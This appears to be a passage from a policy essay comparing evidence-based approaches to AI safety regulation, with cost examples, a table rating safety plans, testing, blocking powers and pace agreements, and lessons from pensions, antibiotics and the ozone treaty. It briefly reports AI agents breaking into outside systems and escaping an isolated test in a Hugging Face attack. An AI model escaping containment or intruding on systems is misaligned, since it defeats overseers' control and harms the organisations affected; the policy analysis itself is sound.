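People who oppose a particular rule often ask for better evidence first. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other academics, argues that a scientific understanding of AI's risks should guide policy and is still limited. It calls for research into marginal risk, meaning the harm AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, and for governments to agree in advance which findings should trigger which rules.

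Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which decide what to study and disclose. Familiar, easily measured harms leave more evidence than new ones. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more proof to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should first adopt rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for these rules, including incident reports, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

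An example shows what each side gets right. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a hazard exists that would cause 30 units of harm a year for ten years. A rule that prevents the harm costs 10 units a year. A reporting duty costs 1 unit and reveals within a year whether the hazard exists.

| Choice | Expected cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 |
| Adopt the rule now and keep it | 100 |
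| Require reports for a year, then adopt the rule only if the hazard exists | 25 |

Waiting is the best choice here, as the academics' proposal suggests, but only if a reporting duty ensures that someone collects evidence in the meantime, as Casper and colleagues insist. The best choice also depends on how early the harm occurs. If the hazard would cause harm of 300 in the first year instead of 30, requiring reports and waiting leads to a loss of 79, while adopting the rule and the reporting duty together, then dropping the rule if the hazard does not exist, leads to a loss of 29.

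The two sides therefore mostly agree on safety plans and incident reports, and both want more outside scrutiny. They disagree mainly about blocking models and slowing the pace, and that disagreement depends on how bad the early harm could be.

Advocates of all four measures call them well-evidenced, but they meet the three parts of that description to different degrees.

| Recommendation | Is the problem real? | Would the remedy work? | Is it better than the alternatives? |
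|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | yes: agents have broken into outside systems, and a government learned of it months later | partly: reports inform officials but don't prevent harm | probably, because it is cheap and makes other rules easier to design |
| Outside testing | yes, for hacking | partly: testers can find dangerous abilities but may miss some | unclear: governments, hired auditors or resident evaluators could do it |
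| Power to block or delay a model | yes for hacking, disputed for larger disasters | plausible, with little evidence so far | disputed: liability might deter harm at lower cost |
| Internationally agreed pace | disputed, because it depends on how fast AI will improve itself | untested | unknown |

Testing can cause harm. The Hugging Face attack began inside an isolated test that the agents escaped, so a law that required more testing would also need rules on containing the models. The supply of testers is another constraint. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked of Australia's plan, "Where are those people in the plan?"

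Evidence on blocking the release of models is harder to find than it should be. We can learn little from the federal decisions to hold back models in 2026 without an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The history of drug approval suggests that such powers can also do harm. The 1962 drug law removed many useless medicines, but Peltzman blamed it for halving the number of new ones. An agreed pace of development has no track record, so its supporters have to argue from the incentives developers face in a race.

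### Where the ratings fail

The ratings broadly fit the record. Safety plans became law in two states, outside testing is central to several current proposals, no American statute allows the government to block a model for safety reasons, and nobody has introduced a treaty on the pace of AI development. But this fit is weak evidence for the ratings, because anyone who rates obstacles after the votes will tend to rate them higher for measures that failed, so the exceptions are more informative.

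Congress has not passed even a reporting duty, although its obstacles are rated low in the table. In 2026, its sponsors combined safety rules with limits on state laws, which tied reporting to a more contentious proposal. Unions and consumer groups opposed the three-year freeze on state laws, not the reports. The low ratings apply to reporting as a separate bill, and companies that want preemption have little reason to let Congress pass one.

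The EU is a larger exception to the pattern in the table. It has 27 governments and a parliament that must agree, yet the Commission can now restrict a frontier model or withdraw it from the market. Most of the companies affected are American, so the costs fell largely outside the EU, and the objections came from governments with developers to protect, led by France. Negotiators also added the rules to a larger law as an election approached. Where the costs fall seems to matter more than the number of veto players, which is consistent with Finnegan's findings on climate policy.

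California's legislature is also an exception. It passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but the governor vetoed it. A table that counts many objecting veto players makes it easy to miss that a single one can block a bill.

Federal officials also did not need a new law to hold models back in 2026. The obstacles apply to statutes, and a government that already has broad powers can avoid them, as US officials did when they made antibiotic stewardship a condition of Medicare payments.

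The preemption vote shows that concentrated interests can lose. The ban on state AI laws had money and Republican leaders behind it, but the Senate removed it almost unanimously once governors and child-safety groups drew public attention to it.

The coming year, with Democrats in control of Congress, will be a fairer test of the ratings. If they are right, outside testing will become law before blocking powers do, and both will need Republican votes. If Australia passes its plan early in 2027, that would add to the evidence that countries regulate frontier AI more readily when the developers are foreign.

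### How AI differs from pensions and antibiotics

The pension cases involve costs now and benefits decades later. The benefits of AI safety rules may come sooner, since agents have already broken into other organisations' systems and much worse harm could follow within years. In the experiments on voters, benefits 5 to 10 years away were about as popular as benefits within two years. For AI safety rules, doubt about the benefits is a more likely obstacle than impatience, because nobody can point to the accidents a successful rule prevents.

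Statutes also become outdated faster for AI than for antibiotics, where a regulated substance such as penicillin stays the same. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act more than five years before it gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on frontier models. If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about 10²⁵ in two years. It would then fall below California's threshold while being just as dangerous.

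The third difference is that pensions have a trusted yearly forecast. Anyone can use the trustees' reports to work out how much each year of delay adds to the eventual American tax rise. Nobody can calculate how much harm a year's delay in AI regulation would do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have neither comparable past events nor an established theory to work from. This is a reason not to base a law on any single probability, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Without an agreed forecast, each side can choose the expert it prefers, and no date forces a decision as 2032 will for American pensions.

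### Methods that could transfer

Appointing an independent adviser is the easiest method to copy. A body like Britain's Climate Change Committee could publish a yearly report on what the latest models can do, how often incidents occur and whether companies follow their plans. It could not forecast as pension trustees do, but its reports could let readers compare claims from year to year. The polls suggest people would trust it, and it would impose few costs on developers. As with carbon budgets, legislators could agree on a target without agreeing on the measures needed to meet it.

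The procedure for closing military bases could deal with outdated thresholds. An agency would revise the definition of a frontier model each year, and the revision would take effect unless Congress passed a resolution against it. Congress has accepted this procedure for technical lists on which members broadly agree. It would be less likely to accept automatic decisions about whether to block models, because the parties disagree about that, as they did about the debt.

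Drafting a bill before a disaster would also work for AI safety, and sponsors have several bills ready. The risk is that a prepared bill may not fit the disaster. The 1962 drug law, for example, addressed effectiveness, although thalidomide had been a safety problem. A bill that covers only the largest models would do little after an accident with a smaller one, whereas a duty to report any serious intrusion by an AI agent would have covered both 2026 incidents.

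Long phase-ins suit AI safety law poorly. Congress could raise the pension age painlessly in 1983 because nobody affected was near retirement, but an AI rule that reached full strength in 2043 would be useless if the danger arrived in 2030. A phase-in of months can still help by giving companies time to hire testers and governments time to write standards. Expiry dates suit AI law better than pension law because rules on fast-changing technology need regular revision, but they would give opponents a chance to let the safeguards lapse.

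The Montreal Protocol's trade limits are an attractive model for enforcing an agreed pace of AI development, but they would be hard to copy. A few companies in a few countries make the most advanced chips, so governments could in principle restrict sales to countries that stay outside an agreement, and the United States already limits chip exports to China. However, the ozone treaty also had other advantages: substitutes existed for the banned chemicals, the United States stood to benefit greatly even if it acted alone, and cheating could be detected. Scientists traced rising CFC emissions to eastern China by sampling the air. Air sampling can't detect a training run, so inspectors would need access to data centres that companies and governments want to keep secret.

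American and Swedish pensions show that reforms last when rival parties have both committed to them. Both parties could still commit to AI regulation, because most Democratic and Republican voters want more of it and most people don't yet trust one party more than the other on the subject. Van Hollen's proposed joint committee could secure that commitment if its members can speak for their parties, as members of the 1983 Social Security commission could. Agreement may become harder if campaign money keeps pushing the parties apart.
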